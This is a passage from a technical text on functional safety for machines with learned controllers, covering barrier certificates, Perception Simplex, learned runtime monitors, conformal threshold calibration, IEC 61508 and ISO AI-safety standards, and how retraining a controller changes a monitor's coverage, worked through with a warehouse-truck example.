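A barrier certificate avoids computing the reachable states. It is a function *B* that assigns a number to each state *x*, and unlike the control barrier function described earlier, low values are safe. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, give the conditions for a machine subject to random disturbances:

- *B*(*x*) is never negative.
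- *B*(*x*) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any state, the expected value of *B* one step later is no higher than its present value.

If all three hold, a machine that starts in state *x*₀ stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − *B*(*x*₀), because a quantity whose average never rises is unlikely to climb far. If it starts at 0.001, its chance of ever reaching 1 is at most one in a thousand.

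If each of the truck's trips lasted an hour, *B* would have to start at or below 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ to meet the operator's target. This figure would be a probability of collision rather than a PFH, and it would hold only for the disturbances in the model.

The method requires a controller, a model of the machine and its disturbances, and a function that meets the conditions in every state. It often scales better than reachability analysis, but finding the function is difficult, so developers may train a network to serve as *B*. Cao and colleagues give the example of a drone in a warehouse whose floor plan changes over time. Training data cover only some of the states the drone may encounter, so a learned certificate can appear valid in all of those states and still fail in others.

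### Perception Simplex

The proofs so far assume the distance to the obstacle is known, but a car's software first has to detect the obstacle. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which public investigation reports existed. In each, the software failed to detect an obstacle or disregarded it. In one, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

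Perception Simplex adds a detector that finds obstacles without classifying them. It uses a LiDAR, a laser scanner with many beams stacked one above another. For each vertical column of measured points, an ordinary geometric algorithm calculates the slope from one point to the next. On flat ground the slope is near zero, and the algorithm marks an obstacle where the slope suddenly changes by more than 10 degrees.

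If two neighbouring beams hit an upright obstacle, the slope between those two points is 90 degrees. The slope has to change from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, so at least one step must be 45 degrees or more, well above the threshold. The detector therefore cannot miss an obstacle that two neighbouring beams hit. If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection depends on the angle between that point and the last point on the ground.

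The beams spread out with distance, so an obstacle must be taller to catch two of them farther away. Bansal and colleagues simplify this to a straight line: the detector always finds an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the LiDAR, its mounting height and the algorithm's settings. With the sensor in a public data set from the robotaxi company Waymo, the required height before this simplification was below half a metre out to the full range of 75 metres.

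A regulator could now set the minimum height *H* of the obstacles that a car must avoid. The detector is certain to see them from (*H* − *b*)/*k* metres, or from the LiDAR's maximum range if that is shorter. Subtracting a safety margin leaves a distance *D* for stopping. With a reaction time *t* and braking at *m*, the car needs *vt* + *v*²/(2*m*), so its maximum safe speed is

*v* = √((*mt*)² + 2*mD*) − *mt*.

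(The published formula has the last term inside the square root, which does not follow from the distance equation.)

In the simulated car, *H* is 0.75 metres, braking is 7.5 metres per second squared and the reaction time is 0.01 seconds. The resulting speed limit is 17.71 metres per second, about 64 kilometres per hour. This implies a guaranteed detection distance of about 21 metres, although the LiDAR reaches 100 metres.

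The reaction time looks too short. Bansal and colleagues measured up to 38 milliseconds for detection and up to 10 for the fault check, not counting the time spent waiting for sensor data. With a reaction time of 48 milliseconds, the speed limit falls to about 17.4 metres per second, and with the truck's 0.3 seconds it falls below 16. The method is still sound, but the published speed is higher than these measurements support.

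Bansal and colleagues tested the complete design in 2,400 simulated runs towards a parked vehicle. In the runs where they hid the vehicle from the learned software, a car starting below 17.71 metres per second did as well as one that braked from the first moment. Above that speed, it collided more often.

Bansal and colleagues also ran the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data, in which 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison flagged 163 of these as missed. After checking the 163 by hand, they attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split in two, which left no real misses. This result agrees with the proof, but many of the obstacles were probably the same vehicles in successive frames.

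The guarantee depends on several assumptions, and some fail more gracefully than others:

| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The obstacle stands still or moves away | The gap shrinks while the car brakes. In the 2.4 seconds it takes to stop from 17.71 metres per second, a cyclist approaching at 5 metres per second covers 12 of the 21 metres. Braking then only softens the impact. |
| Every beam that hits a surface returns to the sensor | Haze cuts the range about tenfold and dense fog about a hundredfold. A range of 100 metres becomes 10 or 1, and the safe speed 12 or 3.6 metres per second. The guarantee survives only if the car recognises the conditions and slows down. A transparent or very absorbent object may stay invisible at any speed. |
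| The obstacle is wide enough | A narrow post can stand between two beams. For the Waymo sensor, the minimum width at 75 metres is just under 18 centimetres. |
| A beam hits the ground in front of the obstacle | The detector has no ground point for comparison. The main Waymo sensor first sees the ground 6.7 metres away, so closer obstacles need extra sensors lower on the car. |
| The obstacle is at least as tall as the rule requires | The certain detection distance is shorter, and the car may not be able to stop in time. |
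| The brakes reach 7.5 metres per second squared | At 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 39 metres to stop from 17.71 metres per second. |

Designers who move the detector to a different machine must check these conditions again. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the bound to an air taxi, where obstacle surfaces must be too large to fit between the laser beams.

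The emergency brake in Perception Simplex acts only on obstacles that the learned software has missed. Once that software reports the obstacle, the monitor releases the brake, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues defend this because hitting a deer, for example, may be better than crashing into another vehicle, and the monitor cannot compare the two outcomes. A warehouse truck would need a stricter rule, because its safety function is to stop for anyone in the zone, whether or not the learned controller has detected them.

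### What a proof adds to a rating

A proof is strong evidence against design errors in the part it covers. An assessor judging systematic capability can check the assumptions and conclusion of a proof of the truck's takeover rule and rely on the theorem prover for the steps between them. The part of the KeYmaera X prover that must be correct for its proofs to be valid is under 2,000 lines of code.

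A proof may cover less of the system than it appears to. In Perception Simplex, the proof covers the step that separates ground from obstacles. The complete detector also filters out noise and groups points into objects. An error in either of these steps could remove an obstacle that the proved step had found, so both need conventional evidence.

A proof contains no failure rates, so it cannot yield a PFH, and the figure for the truck's chain stays at 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A proof can help with hazards that a monitor misses even when none of its parts is broken. The truck's target limits such misses to one demand in 100,000. After a proof, they can come only from an error outside the proved part or from a false assumption. But if one demand in 1,000 involved a load that overhangs the scanner's beam, the miss rate would be 100 times the limit. Engineers would still have to use data about the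 warehouse to estimate how often each assumption fails.

A proof also does not show that the model matches the world. Platzer remarks that renaming a verified model of a bouncing ball "car" does not make any car safer. Similarly, a proof that the truck's 2.5-metre zone is deep enough could be correct, but on a damp floor the loaded truck would still hit a pallet because its brakes would not reach the deceleration assumed in the model.

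Prebet and colleagues found such a mismatch between the specification and the simulator in their own case study. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's original setting it lowered the target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would therefore accelerate to 15 when told to brake. A monitor proved correct for the specification would have chosen "brake" to avoid a collision. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that verified properties of a model are useful in practice only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system and to assumptions about its environment.

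### Checking the model during operation

Some of these mismatches can be measured while the machine runs. Besides its check on the controller, ModelPlex can generate a model monitor, which tests whether the model allows the latest change in the machine's state. In Platzer's verified model, a ball bounces without losing energy, so a real ball would fail the test at its first bounce.

On the loaded truck, a model monitor could check that full braking reduces the speed by at least 0.1 metres per second in each 0.1-second cycle. Worn brakes that decelerate the truck at only 0.8 metres per second squared would reduce its speed by 0.08 metres per second and fail the check. But the monitor would detect this during a stop, when the truck may already be too close to the pallet. A test stop at the start of each shift would reveal the fault earlier.

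A strict model monitor can also make the protection useless. Prebet and colleagues used a shield that restricts the network's choices only while the surroundings behave as modelled. The simulator differed so much from the model that a full check would have switched the shield off in most situations, so they tested only whether the current state lies inside the invariant set. This made the shield usable, but the proof no longer covers it when the simulator departs from the model in ways this test does not detect.

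Cao and colleagues apply the idea to learned barrier certificates. If the certificate is valid, *B* should not rise on average, so their monitor accumulates evidence of a rise by multiplying a running score, which starts at 1, by 1 + *λ*(*B*new − *B*old) at each step. The weight *λ* (here not a failure rate) may depend on past data but must be small enough that the score never becomes negative. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/*α*. If the certificate is valid, the probability of any alarm during a run is at most *α*, however long the run lasts.

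With *α* = 5%, the monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches 20. Suppose *B* starts at 0.01 and the monitor always uses the largest permitted weight, 1/*B*old. Each factor is then the new value of *B* divided by the old one, so the score is the current value divided by the first, and the alarm is raised when *B* reaches 0.2. Cao and colleagues instead adapt the weight to the rises and falls observed so far.

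In a test on a learned policy that turns images and language instructions into actions, the monitor combined with a predefined intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs and added an average of 0.43 milliseconds to each step.

The mathematical guarantee limits false alarms, but a SIL depends on missed hazards. Cao and colleagues note that an alarm is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction that the machine is about to become unsafe. An invalid certificate may also go unnoticed until after an accident, so a builder who wants to count this monitor towards coverage needs separate evidence of how often it reacts in time.

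At *α* = 5%, a truck that makes 20 trips a day could stop for a false alarm once a day. To limit this to once a year, the builder would have to raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 7,300, and the monitor would then take longer to react to a certificate that had really failed.

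## Monitors that are themselves learned

Most of the monitors described so far compare a measured quantity with a limit that an engineer can calculate. Suppose the warehouse truck must also stop at a yellow line painted across the aisle. Forklifts cross from the side just beyond it. The laser scanner cannot detect paint, so the learned driver finds the line in its camera image. If sunlight reflects off a wet floor and the network places the line 3 metres too far ahead, the truck drives into the crossing. The scanner reacts only once a forklift is inside the zone, which may be too late.

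To write a rule against this error, an engineer would need to know which patterns of pixels cause the network to misplace the line. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) consider it impossible to work this out from first principles. Vision networks often give wrong answers with high confidence when an image contains something new or has minor corruptions, and they become less accurate when the light, weather or background changes. In one of the paper's simulations, an aircraft taxis along a runway using a network trained on clear mornings. Rain starts after 20 seconds, the network's position estimates immediately deteriorate, and the aircraft leaves the runway in all 20 runs.

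Designers therefore often train the monitor as well. This brings back the problem the monitor was meant to avoid, because the behaviour of part of the shutdown layer now comes from data.

### From an image to an alarm

A learned monitor usually turns its input into a single score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The methods differ in what the score measures.

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much an input differs from the training data. Sinha and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. They train it only on images from the clear mornings. In operation, the monitor measures the difference between each new image and the autoencoder's rebuilt version. The difference grows when it rains because the training images included no wet runways.

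Uncertainty estimates measure how much several answers to the same question differ. An engineer might train five copies of the truck's line-finding network from different random starting points and run them all on each image. If they place the line at 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 metres, the monitor does not intervene, but if the answers range from 2 to 7 metres, it stops the truck. A version that takes less computation runs one network several times, with a random selection of its units switched off each time. But all five copies learned from the same images, so they may all give the same wrong answer.

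A learned failure predictor needs examples of failure. Engineers record many runs, label each as a success or a failure, and train a second network to tell them apart, often from the controller's internal values. Real failures may be scarce. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) therefore degrade existing data sets on purpose and use them to train a monitor that predicts when a network's output poses a safety risk. Their initial experiments used images of speed signs.

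These scores measure error only indirectly, since an unusual image may be harmless and the network may misread a familiar-looking one. Sinha and colleagues call such detectors heuristics that correlate with faults, and cite a proof that out-of-distribution detection cannot be learned reliably in some settings. Designers also have to decide how large an error counts as a fault, because a network's estimate is never exactly right. For the taxiing aircraft, Sinha and colleagues allow 7 degrees of heading error and 1.3 metres of sideways error.

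*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures for comparing monitors: the hazard a monitor removes (safety gain), the hazard that remains (residual hazard), and the useful work lost to its interventions (availability cost). Suppose the line-finding network misreads 50 of 1,000 images, and the monitor catches 40 of these but also rejects 30 good readings. If every error is equally dangerous, the safety gain is 0.04, the residual hazard 0.01 and the availability cost 0.03.

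Some errors are more dangerous than others. For example, a car's failure to detect a pedestrian usually does less harm if the pedestrian is on the pavement than if they are on the road. Guerin and colleagues therefore want designers to state how much harm each kind of error would do. They also warn that the results hold only for the network and operating conditions tested.

### Robot alarms in RESCUE

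A monitor can recognise failures accurately and still be useless if its alarms come too late or interrupt too much good work. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems on simulated robot arms run by two learned controllers, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which turned camera images and written instructions into arm movements. The main tests used 481 task variants for each controller, with disturbances such as sensor noise. Of the 1,562 runs across all the tests, 262 failed, all because the robot had not finished after 220 steps.

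Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the complete state of the simulator and the controller every 8 or 10 steps. They restarted about 10,000 of these saved states at least four times each with small random disturbances, which produced 128,340 alternative endings. In some restarts the controller continued as before, while in others the arm first ran a fixed recovery script of pausing, putting down anything in the gripper, and pulling back. They counted a state as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

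This is an experimental counterpart to the recoverable set in the Simplex architecture, and like that set, it depends on the fallback. Of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures in the main tests, only 14 had a saved state from which continuing was good enough. Using the recovery script instead raised the number to 33, and allowing either option raised it to 34. In tests with a deliberately weakened version of the controller, however, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 in one condition and from 51 to 41 in another.

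Four kinds of monitor were tested on these runs. One counts how long the gripper has gone without moving more than a centimetre, and another measures how abruptly the commands change. Neither is learned, apart from a threshold tuned on data. A third samples eight possible actions from π0.5 and measures how much they differ. The fourth is a learned failure predictor in the style of an earlier method called SAFE, with OpenVLA-OFT's internal values as its input. For each monitor, the team chose a threshold that should give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, and then counted the false alarms in new runs:

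| Monitor | Controller | False alarms (target 5%) | Extra cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time without progress | OpenVLA-OFT | 7.25% | 0.084 resets |
| Disagreement between samples | π0.5 | 2.3% | 0.024 resets |
| Learned failure predictor | OpenVLA-OFT | 26.5% | 0.499 resets |

The 26.5% is an average over three versions of the learned predictor. Part of the gap between the learned predictor and the progress monitor may be due to the predictor's harder test. It was tested on basic tasks that were absent from its training data, whereas the progress monitor was tested on new runs of familiar tasks. But a designer would especially want the 5% to hold on unfamiliar tasks.

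The last column compares stopping and restarting the task at every alarm with never intervening. Losses and savings are measured in resets, and a typical successful run counts as a tenth of a reset. When the progress monitor correctly stopped a failing OpenVLA-OFT run, it saved 87 steps on average, worth 0.09 resets. A false alarm lost the equivalent of 1.24 resets, because the robot had to restart a task it would have completed. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 correct ones, and the monitor would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of 1.01%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at only 2.0 to 3.3%.

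In the main tests, none of the monitors beat a policy of never intervening. A plain timer that stopped every run at step 168 did better than the progress monitor, adding an estimated 0.004 resets. With weakened controllers that failed more often, the learned predictor did save money in three of six evaluations.

The break-even figures are based only on lost time. They do not carry over to the truck, because a much higher false-alarm rate would be worth accepting if a failed run could injure somebody. The timing and the gap between the target and the realised rate are more worrying for a safety engineer.

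With OpenVLA-OFT, the progress monitor raised alarms on failing runs at step 133 on average. In the 14 failures that were recoverable by continuing, the last good opportunity to recover came at a median of step 44. For every monitor, more than half of the alarms that could be compared with this last opportunity came after it. However, alarms at random times would also have been late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, because the opportunity ends so early. The learned predictor's timing in the main tests was within the range expected from random alarms.

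The experiment also casts doubt on the metrics researchers usually use to rank such monitors. A common one is the probability that a monitor scores a failed run higher than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every failure here lasted the full 220 steps, so a counter of elapsed time scored a perfect 1.0. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues limited the progress monitor to the early part of each run, its result on this metric fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

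These were all simulations, in which a late alarm meant an unfinished task rather than an accident. A robot arm that stops late may still stop before it hurts anyone, but for the truck at the yellow line, a late alarm counts as a miss.

### Error rates beside the SIL bands

A SIL limits dangerous failures, so the 26.5% spurious-trip rate does not count against it directly. At 20 journeys a day, the truck would have about five spurious trips. A designer could raise the threshold to get rid of them, but the monitor would then miss more real faults, which do count against the SIL.

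Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, give the link between the two scales. If every answer is either right or wrong, and each input is weighted by how often it occurs in service, a network's error rate is the same quantity as the PFD in IEC 61508. For a monitor, the relevant error is a missed fault:

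| Monitor | Faults missed | Risk reduction | PFD band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time without progress, π0.5 | 48% | 2 | Below SIL 1 |
| Time without progress, OpenVLA-OFT | 12% | 8 | Below SIL 1 |
| Yang and Wang's rule for pedestrian detection | 2 of 31 | 15 | SIL 1 |
| Sinha and colleagues' aircraft monitor | At most 5% | 20 | SIL 1 |

The first two rows overstate the monitors' performance because late alarms are counted as successes. The last row is a statistical bound that holds under conditions explained below. None of these monitors has a SIL, which would also require hardware figures and evidence about the development process.

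The truck needs far more than SIL 1. At 500 demands a year, its target allows one miss in 100,000 demands, or one every 200 years. If each demand depended on a monitor that misses 5% of faults, the truck would have 25 misses a year.

Better training cannot close this gap completely. Bensalem and colleagues divide a network's error into three parts. One comes from imperfect training and another from the limits of the chosen type of network. The third, the Bayes error, remains even for the best possible classifier, because some inputs have no certain answer. If one camera image in 1,000 is so blurred that either label is equally likely to be right, no classifier can do better than one error in 2,000, which alone excludes SIL 4. A better camera might reduce the Bayes error.

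Engineers can sometimes argue that a conventional safety program may be free of errors. Bensalem and colleagues think a learned model is unlikely to be error-free in any real application, because failures are too easy to find.

### Calibrating the threshold

A designer who cannot prove a monitor correct can still try to limit how often it misses a fault. Sinha and colleagues do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that works for any score, however poor, and needs no assumption about the shape of the score's distribution.

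The designer first records trial runs in which the aircraft's true position is known. For each run, the designer notes the monitor's score at the first moment the network's error exceeds the permitted 7 degrees or 1.3 metres. Runs without such a fault are not used. Suppose this yields 99 scores, and the designer will tolerate missing 5% of faults. The designer sorts the scores and sets the threshold at the fifth lowest. If a new fault comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 gaps below, between and above the recorded scores. Five of those gaps are below the threshold, so the monitor has a 5% chance of missing the fault.

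The general bound has three terms:

P(missed fault) ≤ *δ* + 1/(*N* + 1) + *TV*.

Here, *δ* is the chosen risk tolerance and *N* is the number of recorded faults. The middle term allows for rounding, because *N* scores divide the scale into only *N* + 1 steps. *TV* is the total variation distance between the distributions of faults in the trials and in service, which is the most that any event's probability can differ between the two. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

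The designer can make *δ* as small as desired, but not the other two terms. For the total to be 1%, the middle term alone must be below 1%, which requires at least 100 recorded faults. With fewer, the guarantee can hold only if the method raises an alarm all the time.

| Permitted share of missed faults | Highest SIL it would support, low demand | Recorded faults needed | Time at one fault a week |
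|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | SIL 1 | 10 | 10 weeks |
| 1% | SIL 2 | 100 | 2 years |
| 0.1% | SIL 3 | 1,000 | 19 years |
| 0.01% | SIL 4 | 10,000 | 190 years |
| 0.001% (the truck's target) | | 100,000 | 1,900 years |

These are minimum numbers. At the minimum, the threshold has to be at the lowest score of any recorded fault, which may cause many false alarms. A better learned driver also makes the work slower, because it produces fewer faults to record. (Testing without any failures needs similarly large samples, as the section on test evidence shows.)

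Engineers could collect faults faster by using a fleet of trucks, or by provoking faults with lamps and wet floors. But provoked faults may differ from those in service, which increases *TV*. If one in 1,000 faults in service comes from low winter sun through a particular skylight, and the trials took place in summer, *TV* is at least 0.001. That uses up the entire allowance for SIL 3, even with a million recorded faults. At the truck's target, a new kind of fault that accounts for one in 100,000 would use up the allowance.

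Sinha and colleagues state that nobody can bound *TV* tightly without further assumptions. This term disappears if the mix of environments stays the same and the trials use the same controller as in service, with a supervisor who knows the true position and triggers the fallback at the first fault. A simulator can meet these conditions exactly. In a warehouse, the lighting, floor and stock change, so the operator has to argue that the changes do not matter. The monitor may miss very few faults there, but the bound does not justify that claim.

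Sinha and colleagues trained the aircraft's vision network on 40,000 images, recorded 100 calibration runs in mixed weather and tested the monitor on another 900. Under the ideal conditions, the share of missed faults stayed within the bound at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even at a tolerance of 5%. At a tolerance of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. Over 80% of the runs in which the monitor stopped the aircraft would otherwise have ended in failure.

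This monitor avoids the problem of late alarms because the controller plans for them. At every step, it chooses only actions after which the aircraft could still brake safely without the camera. In another example, a drone has to cross a road and can land only on either side of it. The controller slows the drone and starts to cross only once it has found a path that keeps a landing site within reach if the vision system fails halfway. The alarm then has to come no later than the first fault, and the fallback is still available when it does. The drawbacks are that the machine is more cautious and that the method does not yet allow a return to normal operation after an alarm.

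### What the standards permit

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, lists artificial intelligence for fault correction in a table of software architecture techniques. The entry is neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, so a developer who uses the technique at those levels has to justify it and agree the reasons with the assessor. This is not a ban, and the entry does not specifically cover a network that checks camera images. In practice, however, assessors tend to read it as advice against AI anywhere in a safety function, so developers assign the safety requirement to a conventional monitor.

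Other standards are stricter. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the technical report TR 5469, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The report offers a classification on two scales. The usage level describes how an AI component can affect safety:

- Level A covers AI that works inside a safety-related system during operation.
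- Level B covers AI that engineers use only to develop such a system.
- Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often it has to act.
- Level D covers AI that designers have separated well enough to rule out any effect.

The technology class describes how far existing methods can provide the evidence. Developers can build and review class I technology under existing standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but other suitable methods are available. Nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods for class III.

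The truck's learned driver is at level C, because it determines how many demands reach the scanner and brake. A learned monitor that stops the truck at the yellow line is at level A. The monitor's class depends on its model. ISO/IEC notes that a model representing a known scientific relationship between a few quantities can be transparent and reasonably complete, and developers can then demonstrate compliance. A network that evaluates images represents no such relationship, so it would be in class II at best. Replacing a simple monitor with a learned one therefore moves AI from a role where the standards allow it to the role where they require the most evidence.

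The report is informative and assigns no SIL to any combination of level and class. Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, could contain requirements, but it was still a draft in spring 2026. Voting and comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which will contain examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The text can still change after that stage.

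Carmakers have had their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, since December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera network failing to detect a pedestrian in fog. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data, test it, monitor it in service and assemble the evidence into an argument. The document does not set permitted error rates for each ASIL, so developers still have to justify why a given rate of missed pedestrians is low enough.

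### Grading by method and architecture

Some engineers want a more direct route from a component's design to a SIL. One proposal uses a Self-Enforcing Network, a small two-layer neural network whose weights come from a table that experts fill in. The table lists 44 requirements, such as hazard analysis, explainability, predictable behaviour and the number of independent channels in the whole system. It also contains an ideal profile for each of SIL 1 to 3 and one for software that is unsuitable for safety. A developer rates how well a new component meets each requirement, and the network finds the most similar profile.

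In the published examples, a conventional rule-based algorithm in a two-channel system was rated SIL 3, and deep learning without any explanation of its outputs was rated unsuitable. Deep learning with some work on explanation was closest to SIL 1 by one measure of similarity and unsuitable by the other. A simple, deterministic network with built-in explanations, much like the Self-Enforcing Network itself, reached SIL 2.

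Such a table can help a development team track missing evidence, but its result is not a SIL in the sense of IEC 61508. The network that reached SIL 2 had not met the requirement for hazard and risk analysis at all, but good marks elsewhere outweighed the gap. An assessor would not accept a safety function without a hazard analysis, however well documented its code was. The profiles also contain no measured rate of missed hazards, so two monitors with the same architecture would get the same grade even if one missed ten times as many faults. The developers acknowledge that they did not consult a broad group of experts and that the ratings may be subjective.

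In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) objects to a similar step in TR 5469, which reasons about safety from a general picture of how AI software is built. The paper, published in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional association, does not discuss the Self-Enforcing Network. TR 5469 describes an AI system as a model that contains knowledge and an algorithm that queries it. It treats the algorithm much like an ordinary software library, which engineers can often handle under IEC 61508.

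Ladkin's counterexample is a NASA research aircraft in which a neural network adjusted the flight controls. The network helped produce the commands that moved the aircraft, rather than supplying predictions to a separate algorithm, so it was one of the main influences on safety. Ladkin concludes that the report does not adequately cover such controllers. He also points out that the report never defines "algorithm", although other standards define it in several conflicting ways.

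A learned monitor fits the report's description better than a learned controller does. Its output indicates, for example, whether the truck's camera reading is reliable, and conventional software acts on that output. For such systems, Ladkin would have engineers use the hazard analysis to identify which outputs can contribute to an accident, and then show that the model produces those outputs accurately. The grade would depend on the outputs, not on the type of network. He offers no easy way to show their accuracy, because the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose workings nobody can analyse, and statistical evaluation of safety software remains controversial.

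This approach at least narrows the task, because the truck's builder would only have to show that the monitor recognises unreliable images in which a misplaced line could send the truck into the crossing. The builder could also avoid having to show this by laying a magnetic strip under the paint a few metres before the crossing. A simple sensor could then trigger the stop, and the builder could calculate the sensor's failure rate in the same way as for the relays and the brake.

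## How changes to the controller affect the monitor's rating

Because a monitor with no broken parts can still miss hazards, the accident rate per hour under frequent demands is roughly

*λ* + *D* × (1 − *C*).

As before, *λ* is the hardware's dangerous failure rate and *D* is the demand rate. The coverage, *C*, is the share of demands on which the monitor detects the hazard and the machine avoids the accident.

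Suppose the truck's learned driver causes one demand per 100 hours and the monitor's coverage is 99%. The truck then has a collision about every 10,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. Broken parts add only 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The total is about 175 times the operator's target of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, although the chain's PFH is in the SIL 2 band. Better relays and springs would hardly change the total. To meet the target with the existing hardware, the monitor would need a coverage of about 99.996%.

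Relays stay in service for years, but a builder may retrain the learned driver every few weeks. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) argue in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that the monitor's coverage, *C*, depends on the controller, so a builder cannot treat it as fixed and measure only the new version's demand rate. They call this solution illusory, though they acknowledge that estimating the two factors separately takes much less testing than estimating the accident rate directly.

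### Coverage as an average

*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) studies systems in which a primary component does the work and a checker looks for errors in its output. For a given input and wrong output, the checker either raises an alarm or does not, so its coverage of that case is 1 or 0. A coverage figure such as 99% is an average over all the primary's errors, weighted by how often each occurs.

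Popov and Strigini give the example of a program, the primary, that calculates the sine of a number between 0 and 2. A checker raises an alarm if the result is greater than 1 or clearly greater than the input. It would catch every error if a faulty primary always returned 1.2, but none if the primary always returned 0. They conclude that a checker's coverage can't be defined without specifying the primary or a population of possible primaries.

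Suppose the truck's monitor faces 100 demands in 10,000 hours of driving. In 90 of them, the learned driver fails to brake for a pedestrian, and the monitor prevents 99% of these collisions. In the other 10, the learned driver heads for a load that juts out above the scanner's beam. The monitor prevents only the half of these collisions in which the beam happens to hit something beneath the load. The builder then retrains the network with many more images of people.

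| Hazard | Coverage | Demands before | Missed before | Demands after | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on foot | 0.99 | 90 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Overhanging load | 0.50 | 10 | 5.0 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Total | 0.94 before, 0.72 after | 100 | 5.9 | 22 | 6.1 |

With the same monitor, the learned driver now causes 78% fewer demands, but the truck has slightly more collisions. If the builder multiplied the new count of 22 demands by the old miss rate of 5.9%, they would forecast 1.3 collisions, less than a quarter of the true number.

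Collisions rise only because the new version makes some errors that the old one did not. If the number of overhanging loads had stayed at 10, the monitor would have missed 5.1 hazards and the truck would have been safer. Popov and Strigini's general rule is that a change to the controller is certain to help only if the new version correctly handles every case the old one did and some that it did not. Fixing a bug that the monitor always caught can make the system less safe if the fix introduces another that the monitor cannot detect.

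A builder can also measure the coverage correctly for each kind of situation but then average with the wrong weights. Suppose the truck meets 9,000 people and 1,000 overhanging loads, and the learned driver fails with one person in 1,000 and one load in 50. That makes 9 failures with people and 20 with loads. If the builder weights the monitor's coverage by how often the truck meets each, the average is 0.94, which predicts 1.7 missed hazards out of 29. The correct weights are the numbers of failures, which give a coverage of only 0.65 and 10.1 missed hazards.

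Popov and Strigini express the difference as a covariance. If *p* is the probability that the primary fails and *C̄* is the coverage averaged over all situations, then

P(undetected failure) = *p*(1 − *C̄*) − cov,

where cov is the covariance, across situations, between the primary's chance of failing and the checker's coverage. In the example it is negative, because the learned driver fails most often where the monitor is weakest. It can also be positive, so an estimate that leaves it out is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

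The same problem limits what engineers can learn by deliberately creating faults. Popov and Strigini accept the method for hardware faults caused by cosmic rays, because a stronger beam of the same radiation produces more faults without changing the mix of faults. They know of no comparable argument for software errors. Bansal and colleagues tested their emergency brake by hiding a parked vehicle from the learned software. Such a test measures how well the brake handles that error, but not how often a particular network will make it.

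### Five versions of a simulated driver

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this effect occurs with a real network. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, they used reinforcement learning to train one network to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. They saved the network at five stages of training.

The monitor was a conventional program that stayed the same throughout. It found objects ahead with a LiDAR, which the network did not use, and estimated their relative speed from two successive scans. It braked when the car came too close to stop in time.

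Each version of the network drove 2,400 scenarios, covering every combination of 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Default traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 other vehicles, and the harder levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. A run ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

The team first recorded every run without the monitor. They then replayed the same driving commands with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last 2 seconds before a recorded crash. Otherwise a false alarm might have slowed the car early in the run and kept it from meeting the hazard under study. Coverage is the share of recorded crashes that the monitor prevented.

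In default traffic, the driver alone crashed 0.95 times per kilometre in its first version and 0.29 times in its fifth. Over the same training, the monitor's coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57. The second version makes the most interesting comparison with the fifth:

| Traffic | Crashes per km, driver alone (2nd → 5th) | Coverage (2nd → 5th) | Crashes per km, with monitor (2nd → 5th) |
|---|---|---|---|
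| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Pedestrians doubled | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
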